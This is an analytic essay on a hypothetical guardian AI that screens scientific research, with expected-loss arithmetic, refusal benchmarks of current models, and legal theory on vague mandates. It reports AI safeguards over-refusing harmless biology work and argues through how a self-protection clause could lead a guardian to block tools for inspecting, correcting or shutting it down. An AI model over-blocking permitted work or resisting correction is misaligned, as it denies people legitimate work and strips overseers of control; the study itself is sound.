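| 1 billion times | 1 in a billion | 10 in a million |

Lost protection hardly matters when the stakes are fairly small. When they are enormous, the ordinary benefits stop mattering and the threshold settles at *d*, so the guardian only has to ask whether the project is more likely to cause a catastrophe than going without it. This usefully corrects Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" in the *Progressive* case, because raising the stakes does not automatically favour a ban if allowing the project and banning it both carry some chance of disaster.

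The value of *d* cannot be one in 100,000 for every project, because across 3 million projects that would add up to 30 extra disasters a year. It will be close to zero for a study of medieval coins and perhaps substantial for a new way of detecting outbreaks. So the guardian has to forecast which projects will be protective, which is at least as hard as forecasting which will be harmful. For example, the mousepox paper's benefit to defenders was as unexpected as its danger.

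A refusal can also do harm by drawing attention. Lewis and colleagues write that bad actors can learn from a public row over whether scientists should have released something which approaches experts find most alarming. They cite al-Qaeda, which began a bioterrorism programme because of American concern about bioterrorism. If people could see which laboratories a guardian had closed, they could use its decisions to list promising weapons, but hiding those decisions would prevent scientists from challenging the mistaken ones.

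### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Many people will feel that something has gone wrong when a one-in-a-million chance decides whether a biologist may work. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he keeps raising the promised sum until even the tiny probability you assign to his story, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the value of the wallet. Someone who always acts on this calculation can be talked into anything if the promised reward is large enough, and a guardian that does the same could be talked into closing a laboratory by a sufficiently terrible story about it.

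Multiplying probability by harm is easier to defend for a guardian than for the man with the wallet, because the guardian makes the same kind of decision millions of times. If it ignored every probability below one in a million, and all 3 million projects sat just under that line, it should expect about three disasters a year. The American biosecurity policy of 2026 sets aside outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely, which is sensible when the worst case is a bad outbreak and reviewers see a limited number of projects. A guardian would be taking a bigger risk if it applied the same cut-off to extinction.

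Lewis and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it, and so information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable. On its own, the first point would make a guardian strictest about the most original research, because it would understand that research least. The second point gives the guardian a reason to find out more before it decides.

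A more damaging objection is that nobody can measure such probabilities. To say that a project has one chance in a billion of causing a catastrophe, the guardian has to be confident that it understands the subject. If there is one chance in 10,000 that it has misunderstood some basic biology, and one chance in 100 that the project would be dangerous in that case, the probability is at least one in a million. A guardian that was honest about its fallibility might never estimate a risk below the threshold for any new kind of experiment.

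Using *d* does not fix the calculation either, because it is equally hard to measure. A virologist who wanted to continue could argue that her work might prevent a pandemic, and she would need only a very small probability of that to outweigh the guardian's probability of harm. When the stakes are vast, the decision depends on which of two tiny guessed probabilities is larger. The designers could require the guardian to have specific evidence of a danger, such as a plausible mechanism or a result from related work, before it counts the danger. This would limit what a frightening story could justify, but the guardian would sometimes miss a surprise like mousepox.

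### Watching, delaying and setting conditions

Besides stopping a project or leaving it alone, the guardian could watch it closely and step in at the first sign of trouble. If watching loses a share *c* of the benefit and prevents a share *r* of the harm, the expected loss is *cB* + (1 − *r*)*pH*. Suppose that *c* is 1 per cent and *r* is 99 per cent. The table compares the three choices when *H* is a million times *B*, with the lost protection left out and each figure given as a multiple of *B*.

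| Response | Average project (1 in 100,000) | Project that set off the alarm (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 10 | 1,000 |
| Stop it | 1 | 1 |
| Watch it | 0.11 | 10 |

For the average project, watching causes about one-ninth as much loss as a ban and much less than doing nothing. A guardian that can watch projects could let nearly all research continue, even if it could not sort projects very well. For a project that has already set off the alarm, a ban is still best, because the 1 per cent of harm that watching fails to prevent is too large. Watching would have to prevent about 99.9 per cent of the harm to be as good as a ban.

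How effective watching can be depends on the danger. An inspector in a nuclear plant has time to notice missing plutonium. The mousepox researchers' first result was itself the dangerous fact, so an observer in the room could only have stopped them from telling others. With a mirror bacterium, the first sign of trouble might come after it had escaped.

Delaying a project is worthwhile if the guardian learns something during the delay. After an alarm, a project has about one chance in 1,000 of being dangerous. If a second judge, equally accurate and fully independent, clears the project, the probability falls to about one in 100,000. That is still ten times the threshold, so the guardian could not yet release it. If a third such judge also clears it, the probability falls to about one in ten million. The guardian could then release roughly 29,400 of the 30,000 harmless projects it had stopped.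 About once every 340 years, it would also release a dangerous project it had stopped.

Those figures hold only if the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If both had read the same papers and lacked the same fact, they would tend to be wrong about the same projects, and the second opinion would add little. New evidence from a safer experiment would help more than another reading of the old evidence. The delay has its own drawbacks, as the tuberculosis researchers found when their temporary pause lasted more than a year.

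Kaffee and colleagues, who write about language technology, note that researchers can often identify potential harms more clearly once they have produced something. So the guardian could approve a project in stages and look again after each result. Scientists might not raise potential harms themselves. In a survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77 per cent of respondents thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. Only 48 people completed the survey, and they were probably more interested in the subject than their peers.

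Conditions work best when the danger lies in a particular use. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* suggests that a scientist can sometimes escape a dual-use dilemma by preventing the misuse while keeping the good uses. The researchers who turned their drug-discovery software toward poisons proposed safeguards rather than a ban on such software. King's College London reports that they suggested developers let others use their models through a controlled online service, and that people have a hotline for reporting anyone working on toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They also pointed out that companies that make chemicals to order faced few checks. A guardian could watch those orders and leave the software alone, since a molecule designed in software cannot poison anyone until someone makes it.

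But a condition meant to make research safer can also reduce protection. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. They published the finding but withheld the genetic sequence until someone developed a treatment. Lewis and colleagues explain that withholding the sequence severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The restriction had made it harder to discover that the toxin was less alarming than it seemed.

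## How often present AI safeguards block ordinary science

The previous section used hypothetical error rates for the guardian, but AI companies already run software that decides which scientific requests to allow. Researchers have begun to measure how many harmless requests this software blocks. Their results range from almost none to more than nine in ten, depending on the model, the kind of question and what counts as a mistake.

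### From a written policy to a blocked request

When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the safeguards blocked almost every question about biology. The company narrowed them two months later, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how. Anthropic first writes a policy, which it calls a constitution, that sets out which content to allow and which to block. It then develops examples from the policy, uses them to train a classifier to sort new requests, and checks that the classifier still catches harmful ones.

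A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the company blocks requests that score above a chosen cut-off. Suppose a pupil's question about how flu spreads scores 0.2 and a virologist's question about flu mutations scores 0.6. A cut-off of 0.5 blocks only the virologist's question, while 0.1 blocks both. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls these its safety margin. The margin was very wide at first because the company thought misuse could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a better classifier would have kept the model from legitimate users for weeks or months.

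The constitution sets the boundary between permitted and forbidden research, and a better classifier cannot correct that boundary. One of Anthropic's examples of dual-use biology is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The revised constitution still forbids virology, toxicology and molecular design. A classifier that blocks a virologist has therefore applied the policy correctly, and the company would not count this as a false positive even if her project endangered nobody. An error rate measured against the policy leaves out all the harmless research that the policy forbids.

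A company can also lower its error rate by changing its policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block 60 per cent fewer requests than before. This is partly because people may now use the model to find weaknesses in software, though not to write programs that exploit them. That part of the improvement did not require a more accurate classifier.

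Fable 5's original safeguards would probably have caught all three of the hypothetical projects used to compare boundary tests. The vaccine study is virology, and the drug container is molecular design. The work on efficient training would probably have come under separate safeguards on developing frontier language models, which Fortune (2026) reported in June. In effect, these policies use the subject-matter test, which also ruled out all three.

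### Which requests go into the total

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, so it depends on which requests are counted. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of all requests, or 1,000 in every million. If biologists make 1 per cent of requests and all the mistakes fall on them, the classifier blocks 1,000 of their 10,000 requests, or 10 per cent. If the mistakes all fall on virologists, who make a tenth of the biologists' requests, it blocks every request they make, even though the overall rate is still 0.1 per cent.

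*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards, found that the classifiers did not refuse a significant amount of ordinary user traffic. They wrongly blocked 1.50 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, but 26.05 per cent of those in GPQA, about 17 times the rate. The GPQA questions are much harder, were written by specialists, and more closely resemble those a working chemist would ask.

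The paper attributes most of this to the classifiers' limited ability. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while giving the same protection. That is encouraging for a guardian AI, which would presumably be far more capable than any present classifier. But better judgement reduces over-blocking only if the designers don't become stricter at the same time. Anthropic became stricter with Fable 5, because a model that can outperform experts on some biological tasks can also give more help to someone who wants to make a weapon.

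Anthropic says the August update to Fable 5's safeguards cut biology-related "fallbacks" by about 85 per cent in testing. A fallback happens when the classifier blocks a request and sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model. The 85 per cent is a relative drop, so the share of biology questions still blocked depends on how many were blocked before. If the old safeguards had blocked 95 per cent of them, and people went on asking the same questions, the new ones would block about 14 per cent. This average would again hide large differences, since a patient asking about a blood test would now usually get through and a toxicologist usually would not.

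### Benchmarks of refused questions

In *Forbidden Science*, the outside researchers Noever and McKee (2025) tested AI models with a fixed set of 512 prompts. Of these, 86 per cent concerned controlled substances, including medicines, and the rest concerned hazardous industrial chemicals and chemicals for recycling plastic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 per cent of the prompts, Grok-2 20 per cent and GPT-3.5-turbo 10 per cent. A model from Mistral tried to answer them all.

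Companies have since replaced these models. The percentages don't measure over-blocking, because some of the prompts asked how to make an illegal drug more potent, which many people would want a model to refuse. However, Noever and McKee found detailed answers to some of the refused questions in a public NIH database, so a determined reader could have found most of what the models withheld in those cases.

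A newer benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set, labelled benign, borderline and dual-use, differ only in the target protein. One set asks for a molecule that binds to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and then to a bacterial toxin. The benchmark also includes 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-designed model should refuse.

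Each model received every prompt five times. The models refused 845 of 4,226 attempts at the benign prompts, or 20 per cent. The table shows how much seven of them differed.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
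| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused nearly all the openly harmful prompts and hardly any of the benign ones. So a model can catch dangerous requests like these without blocking many harmless ones. Mistral Large 3 refused almost no prompts of either kind.

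Weidener and colleagues rate each model by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. Grok scores highest, at 0.787, and Gemini scores 0.132. But the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, and a molecule that binds to a toxin might serve as an antidote. Someone who wants a model to help with such work would not count Gemini's answers as failures. If we instead subtract the benign rate from the refusal rate on openly harmful prompts, most of the gap disappears, with Grok at 0.970 and Gemini at 0.922.

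Opus 4.7 was stricter than Opus 4.6, with no measured benefit. It usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompts changed in the other direction. But the benchmark could hardly have shown a benefit, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and openly harmful prompt. Anthropic may have been trying to stop kinds of requests that the benchmark doesn't include.

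When the target was a human protein, the safeguards resembled a boundary test based on the type of task. Anthropic's four models refused 10.1 per cent of requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6 per cent of requests to design an enzyme. When the protein came from a borderline pathogen, the organism's name was nearly enough by itself to cause a refusal. The models refused everything except requests to write analysis software, of which they refused 35 per cent. None of the four helped a scientist who wanted a molecule that binds to a tuberculosis protein. A year earlier, NIH had suspended tuberculosis grants under a different definition of danger.

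These results call for caution. The prompts came from templates and covered only protein design, and three other AI models classified most of the answers. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals gave the same reason, which suggests that a filter around the models was responsible and that the test measured the whole service rather than the model's own judgement. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals themselves. All 19 models predate Fable 5. Still, the differences between models are too large for these problems to explain.

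*BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a way to screen biological designs made by AI, tested three Claude models on toxin sequences and harmless ones. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 per cent of the toxins but only 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused nothing, but it also let every toxin pass. The only sequence it flagged was a harmless one, for supposedly containing invalid codes.

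It is unclear whether a refusal should count as recognising a toxin. *BioFirewall* treats refusals as policy responses, because a model can decline a whole topic without examining the sequence. Counting them as detections changes the measured detection rate by a factor of about ten. A guardian AI's records would also need to separate refusals from detections. Similarly, counting the tuberculosis projects NIH suspended as dangerous research would greatly overstate how well the 2025 order identified danger.

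### What users report

A user who does research and teaches biology complained about these refusals on OpenAI's community forum, in a post titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, after more than a year of refused requests. The user objected most to the unpredictability, because it is hard to rely on a research assistant that may refuse a routine task just before a deadline. The user also argued that the restrictions are especially hard on scientists in Brazil and other countries where laboratories, software and reagents are scarce, since AI tools could have made up for some of the shortage.

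Over-blocking became a running joke after the launch of Fable 5. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes an observer who said after the August update that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". We can't estimate how often safeguards go wrong from the joke or the forum post, because people who got their answer had no reason to write about it.

Users can complain only about refusals they notice. Anthropic's safeguards on frontier AI development were at first invisible to users. The company later told Fortune that it would make them visible, and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A researcher who gets a worse answer without being told why may conclude that the model is bad at the subject, and the safeguard's error then goes unrecorded. To count a guardian's errors,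 its designers would have to disclose every intervention, at least to the people affected.

### Exemptions for verified researchers

Companies also try to reduce over-blocking by relaxing the safeguards for people they have checked. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has the full safeguards, and Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The difference between their scores is therefore a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Mythos scores 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6 per cent. Anthropic gives only the Mythos score, 85.1 per cent, for designing new proteins that bind to a target. An average scientist would hardly notice the safeguards, but they might make Fable useless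 to a protein designer.

In August 2026, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. It had just enrolled the first participants in a programme, run with the US government, to give them access to Mythos. In September, it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. IntuitionLabs described the company's Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only at the time of Mythos 5.1. Researchers can now apply, but access isn't guaranteed. Anthropic was further along in cybersecurity, where it at one point extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. These announcements don't show what share of the world's biologists can use the less restricted models.

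The programmes judge the applicant more than the individual project, as the PATRIOT Act did when it barred certain people from possessing dangerous microbes. This helps a well-known institute whose questions look alarming more than it helps a student or small laboratory that nobody has vetted. An exemption may also depend on a government. Anthropic could not offer Mythos 5 for a time, and restored access to a set of American organisations only after the US government approved.

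Vetting cannot guarantee good intentions either. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped people who appeared to be professional researchers, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic therefore combines permission with monitoring, and by default keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to check for misuse. A guardian AI could likewise let the virologists study vaccine escape on condition that it could monitor their work.

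### Blocking an answer and stopping a laboratory

A biologist whose request is mistakenly refused may still get help from another model. Opus 5 can answer what Fable 5 declines, and 13 of the 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused no more than 6 per cent of the benign prompts. These alternatives limited the harm when Anthropic banned nearly a whole science and narrowed the ban later, an approach that a commenter on Hernández's post had recommended for AGI. Frustrated customers also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to hurry. A guardian AI that took the same approach would have closed most of the world's biology laboratories for two months, and it would lack that commercial pressure because it would have no customers.

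In another respect, a guardian would have an easier task than a classifier. Tom's Guide notes that an honest researcher's questions may overlap heavily with those of somebody trying to make a bioweapon. A classifier that receives only the text has to treat them alike, whereas a guardian with worldwide surveillance could also observe the laboratory, the orders for materials and the earlier experiments. AI companies already look beyond single requests to some extent. In its 2025 report on the safeguards for an earlier group of models, Anthropic listed offline monitoring, access controls and threat intelligence alongside its classifiers. Present classifiers may therefore have higher error rates than a guardian would on the same projects.

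The benchmarks contain only questions that somebody could label in advance. A human protein with no biosecurity warning counts as benign, and the dual-use prompts come partly from the American list of select agents. The hardest projects for a guardian would be those that experts disagree about, such as the vaccine-escape study, and a benchmark cannot score a decision when nobody knows the right answer. The tests also don't show how much harm the safeguards have prevented, because nobody knows what people would have done with the answers they didn't get.

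A refusal can already stop an experiment when an AI system runs it. Weidener and colleagues describe an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 directed tests of more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, while people only prepared reagents and handled supplies. They also cite a test of AI agents in protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task. A typical design project has at least four steps, from predicting a structure to checking the finished design, and a refusal at any step ends the run. If each step had an independent 10 per cent chance of a mistaken refusal, about a third of harmless four-step projects would not finish.

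## Whether vague harm criteria produce wide discretion or over-blocking

Anthropic's safeguards apply a written policy that names virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a biologist can find out that it covers her field, even if she thinks it far too strict. A guardian AI whose mandate mentioned only "harm" or "threats" would give her much less to go on. It might have wide discretion, meaning room to choose between answers that its rules all allow, so that nobody could predict its decisions. Or it might block every project that the words could cover. Which of these happens depends mostly on how the guardian weighs the risk of blocking safe research against the risk of allowing dangerous research, and on who can influence it.

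### Borderline cases and unforeseen ones

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. "Vehicle" has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of borderline ones, where people who know the language well can still argue either way.

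In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart added the idea of "open texture", which he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A rule has open texture because a case may arise that its writers didn't foresee, such as a delivery drone under a rule banning vehicles from a park. Waismann thought more exact rules could cure vagueness but not open texture, because no definition anticipates everything. Hart concluded that in unforeseen cases officials have to choose between the interests at stake, such as quiet in the park and a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car.

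A ban on "harmful" research has to deal with both borderline cases and unforeseen ones. Research on how a virus might escape a vaccine is a borderline case, since people can know exactly what the virologists plan and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Mirror bacteria were once an unforeseen case. A more exact definition would help with the vaccine research, but not with the next danger that nobody has thought of.

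Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck there as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule hardly seems meant for it. Fuller argued that readers have to ask what a rule is for, even when its words look clear. This helps a guardian AI when a rule's purpose is clearer than its words. But the purpose of a ban on harmful research is to prevent harm, so a guardian that asks about the purpose still has to decide what "harm" means.

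Specialists also have trouble with the word "harmful". In a survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 56 per cent of language technologists agreed with a definition of dual use as "any task that can be intentionally used for a harmful (secondary) purpose", but most found it too vague. They wanted to know what counted as a "task" and as "harmful".

The revised definition describes harm as negative effects that people perceive, particularly people in marginalised groups. It excludes "sanction", which is roughly violence that those in power consider justified. Kaffee and colleagues wrote the definition for a checklist for researchers to fill in about their own work, where this exclusion may do little damage. It would be a serious flaw in a guardian's mandate, because the guardian would be in power and could classify anything it did to a laboratory as sanction.

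### Deciding beforehand or case by case

Lawyers call a speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour a rule because its drafters decided in advance how fast is too fast. They call a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed a standard because a court decides that afterward. Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write because somebody has to study the subject first, but a standard costs more each time an official applies it or a citizen pays a lawyer to predict what an official will do. Rules therefore suit common conduct that varies little from case to case, and standards suit rare, varied conduct.

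In a simplified model, a rule that costs *F* more to write than a standard and saves *s* per case pays for itself after *F*/*s* cases. If precise rules for research cost an extra $50 million to write and saved $1,000 per project in reviews and advice, they would pay for themselves after 50,000 projects, which would take about six days at 3 million projects a year.

This suggests writing precise rules for the ordinary work done in most laboratories and keeping a standard for unusual cases. The AI Nanny's mandate uses a standard for everything. A guardian could presumably judge each project with very little effort, which would reduce the burden of applying a standard. But Kaplow also counted the burden on people who have to predict the decision, and a guardian reduces that only if they can consult it before they start.

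### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

American courts will strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if people cannot tell what it forbids. The Supreme Court's classic description, from *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), is a law so unclear that people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Courts object to vague laws mainly because they don't give fair notice, which traps people who are trying to comply, and because they let police and prosecutors decide for themselves whom to pursue, which invites arbitrary enforcement.

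The case closest to a guardian's mandate is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), because it concerned a definition based on the risk of harm. A federal law increased the prison sentence for people with a gun and several earlier convictions for violent crimes. One clause counted as violent any crime that involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had struggled with these words for years, and the Supreme Court had tried to settle their meaning in four earlier cases. In *Johnson* the Court abandoned that effort, finding that the clause left judges uncertain about how to estimate the risk of a crime and how much risk was enough.

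A guardian told to stop "threats" would face the same two uncertainties. The Court objected partly because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, such as a typical burglary, and estimate its risk. It saw no general problem with applying a phrase like "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A guardian would fall between these two cases, since it would have an actual research plan but would have to imagine the results.

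The vagueness doctrine exists mainly to protect people from punishment. If the guardian only stopped projects, a scientist who guessed wrong would lose her work but not her liberty, so fair notice would matter somewhat less than in a criminal court. Arbitrary enforcement would matter more, because a court can strike down a vague law but could not strike down the mandate of a machine with more power than any government.

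### Two readings of the self-protection clause

The vaguest goal in the AI Nanny's mandate is to stop technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. Read narrowly, this covers only technologies that would probably make the Nanny's job impossible if people used them, but read broadly, it covers any technology that might lower the Nanny's chances of success at all. Both readings fit the text because it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be or how much the Nanny's ability must be reduced.

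| Research | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered plague | Stopped | Stopped |
| A rival AI meant to seize power | Stopped | Stopped |
| Stronger encryption | Permitted | Stopped; it hides messages from surveillance |
| Large increases in human intelligence | Permitted | Stopped; people might outwit the Nanny |
| Tools for inspecting how advanced AI systems reach decisions | Permitted | Stopped; they might expose weaknesses |
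| Methods for correcting or shutting down an advanced AI | Disputed | Stopped |
| A safe and more intelligent successor | Permitted, to prepare the handover | Stopped, or done only by the Nanny |

Under the broad reading, the guardian would forbid the inspection tools, the shutdown methods and the successor, so people would lose the research they need to oversee or replace it. Even the narrow reading might forbid the shutdown methods. The Nanny's first goal gives it a strong inhibition against modifying its own goals, and a tool that lets other people modify them could count as a threat to that goal. Goertzel considers the complaint that people couldn't fix a mistake they noticed in the Nanny's goals, and doesn't deny it. He also imagines somebody finding a fatal flaw in the whole approach shortly after the Nanny starts, but writes only "Oops" in response.

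Two of his other replies favour a broad reading. One is to the argument that any AI will seek power, as humans do. Goertzel says this happens in systems competing with rough equals, whereas the Nanny would be smarter and more powerful than any human and would have "the maintenance of this situation for 200 years" among its goals. That goal isn't on his list of seven. If the Nanny had it, even the narrow reading would forbid research that made people much more intelligent, because that research would directly threaten the goal.

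In the other reply, someone learns how to build a safe superintelligence only 20 years after the Nanny takes over. Goertzel agrees that humanity would have to wait another 180 years, and recommends patience. But his third goal requires the Nanny to hand over control "within 200 years", which permits a handover in year 20. He apparently reads his own deadline as a fixed term, a difference of 180 years, even though he wrote the goal as a short sentence in plain English.

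The duty to hand over control is also the best argument for the narrow reading, since the Nanny could not hand over control if it blocked all research on a successor. But the Nanny could do the research itself, which would satisfy the mandate without letting any outsider examine the successor's aims before the successor took control.

Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" imagines the broad reading. Its Machines run the world economy and must not let humanity come to harm. Since humanity would suffer without them, they arrange small business losses that remove their organised opponents from positions of influence. The story isn't evidence about real systems, but it shows how an AI could reason in a few steps from preventing harm to protecting itself, even if its mandate has no self-protection clause.

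*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* defines the duty more narrowly. The night-watchman would stop actions that would "take away" its ability to protect the world, which is a stricter test than whether they threaten that ability. Its duty to resist shutdown also has an exception for procedures agreed in advance, so the mandate includes a lawful way to switch it off. The exception doesn't mention the research people would need before deciding to use such a procedure. A drafter could add that work on inspecting, correcting or replacing the guardian never counts as a threat merely because it might succeed. Builders of a rival AI would then have a reason to describe their project as oversight, so the guardian would still have to distinguish rival projects from real oversight.

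### Majority opposition and openness to correction

Goertzel gave the Nanny two constraints that might prevent the broad reading. It is inhibited from doing what a strong majority would oppose, and it must consider that it may have misread its goals.

The first brake would probably stop the Nanny from announcing that nobody may ever study how to replace it, since most people would surely object. But few people would have a view about any one obscure laboratory, so the Nanny could close the laboratories that inspect AI systems one at a time. The brake would prevent this only if the Nanny considered what people would think of the whole series, but the goal refers only to actions and their results.

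The Nanny would estimate what people would think of a decision if they knew about it, without holding a vote. Its estimate would depend on how it imagined explaining the decision to them. It could describe the same closure as "we closed a laboratory that was looking for ways to disable the system that prevents plagues" or "we closed a laboratory that was checking whether the system works." The mandate also doesn't specify how large a strong majority is, or how the Nanny should weigh an inhibition against a duty when they conflict.

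The duty of open-mindedness only helps if someone notices the Nanny's mistake and explains it well. That person has to know about the decision and understand how the Nanny reached it, and research on inspecting AI systems would provide that understanding. If the Nanny has already read the self-protection clause broadly and stopped that research, the people it is supposed to listen to will have less to tell it. The duty also doesn't require the Nanny to suspend a decision while it considers an objection. It covers only misinterpretation, so a scientist who thought the Nanny had correctly understood a bad goal would have no grounds for complaint.

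Both brakes would restrain a Nanny that already interpreted its mandate sensibly much more than one that didn't, because the same system interprets both the brakes and the self-protection clause.

### Is a safe Nanny as hard as a benevolent AI?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raise the same problem more generally in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They suggest that a safe Nanny might be as hard to build as a fully Friendly AI, even though its job sounds more modest. Besides recognising threats, the Nanny would have to know which ways of preventing them people would find worse than the threats themselves.

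Goertzel had answered a stronger version of the objection the year before, the claim that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stayed Friendly. He called this "wholly implausible", partly because the Nanny would not rewrite itself and partly because nobody can be sure what will happen when people create something massively more intelligent than themselves. He thought the Nanny was, by comparison, merely a very difficult science and engineering problem.

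He also considered whether turning a general AI into a Nanny might be the hard part. He thought this would probably not be much of an issue for a system like OpenCog, which represents its goals explicitly, but might be more serious for an AI that closely imitates the human brain, if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it represents things. The leading AI models of 2026 are trained networks, and their designers cannot simply read a list of goals in them. They resemble the second kind in this respect, so by his own test the objection is stronger now than it was in 2011.

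The objection is stronger against some mandates than others. A guardian that only had to stop free-living replicators would need to know a lot about replicators but little about human values, although it would still need limits on how it stopped them. A guardian told to prevent "harm" would need to know nearly everything people care about, because it would have to work out what counts as harm if its drafters hadn't.

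### What vagueness does to the guardian and to researchers

A vague mandate can change the outcome in three ways, which need different remedies. The simplest is by leaving the guardian a free choice. If "threat" could mean either of two things and the mandate doesn't settle which, two equally informed guardians might give opposite verdicts on the same project. Their verdicts would be unpredictable, but not biased toward blocking or allowing research.

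Vague criteria tend to produce over-blocking when the guardian treats missing a threat as much worse than stopping harmless work. Suppose it treats missing a threat as a million times worse, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its designers meant "threat" to cover a certain kind of project. As in the earlier calculation, it should then stop anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being a threat, and 1 per cent is 10,000 times that. Such a guardian has almost no discretion in doubtful cases, because it is in effect applying a strict rule based on the broadest possible meaning of the criteria.

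This is the main reason to expect a vague mandate to cause over-blocking. NIH officials had no such formula when they suspended the tuberculosis projects in 2025, but they too stopped whatever might "potentially" be dangerous.

The remaining effect, which lawyers call a chilling effect, occurs before the guardian does anything. Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) analyses how people keep quiet even when the law protects what they want to say, because they aren't sure what is protected and know that courts make mistakes. Schauer thought that wrongly suppressing speech was usually worse than wrongly allowing it, so he argued that the law should err on the side of allowing speech. A guardian's designers would probably want it to err on the side of blocking research, so their mandate would increase the chilling effect that Schauer wanted to reduce.

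A little arithmetic shows how this works. Let *V* be what a scientist gains from finishing a project, *L* what she loses if the guardian stops it halfway, and *q* the chance that it does. The project is worth starting only if (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *qL*, which means that

*q* < *V* / (*V* + *L*).

If losing the project would hurt her three times as much as finishing it would help her, she gives up once *q* reaches 25 per cent. She might estimate *q* at 1 per cent under a clear rule and go ahead, but at 30 per cent under a vague one and drop the project, even if the guardian would have allowed it.

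There is some evidence that scientists behave this way. In 2003 critics in the US Congress questioned a list of NIH grants, many for research on sexual behaviour and HIV, and the House of Representatives narrowly rejected an attempt to cancel a few. The sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed 82 of the scientists on the list for *The Chilling Effect* (2008). About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. The scientists who replied may have been those who felt most strongly, and they were reacting to political hostility as much as to an unclear rule, but they had far less to fear than a scientist under a guardian would.

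Kaffee and colleagues found a milder form of this in a field with hardly any prohibitions. They asked respondents how they prevented misuse of their work, and the largest group, 31.8 per cent, said they took no steps. The most common step, reported by 22.7 per cent, was to choose tasks they believed were not prone to harmful use. One respondent described looking for niche tasks that "(hopefully) can't be generalised". This caution did good if they judged the risks well, but none of them described a method for doing so. Some may therefore have abandoned harmless work, and others may have chosen tasks that were less safe than they looked.

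Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that an unclear standard can lead people to comply either too much or too little. Some comply too little because the uncertainty gives offenders a chance of escaping liability. A reckless company that would certainly lose under a clear rule might gamble on a vague one.

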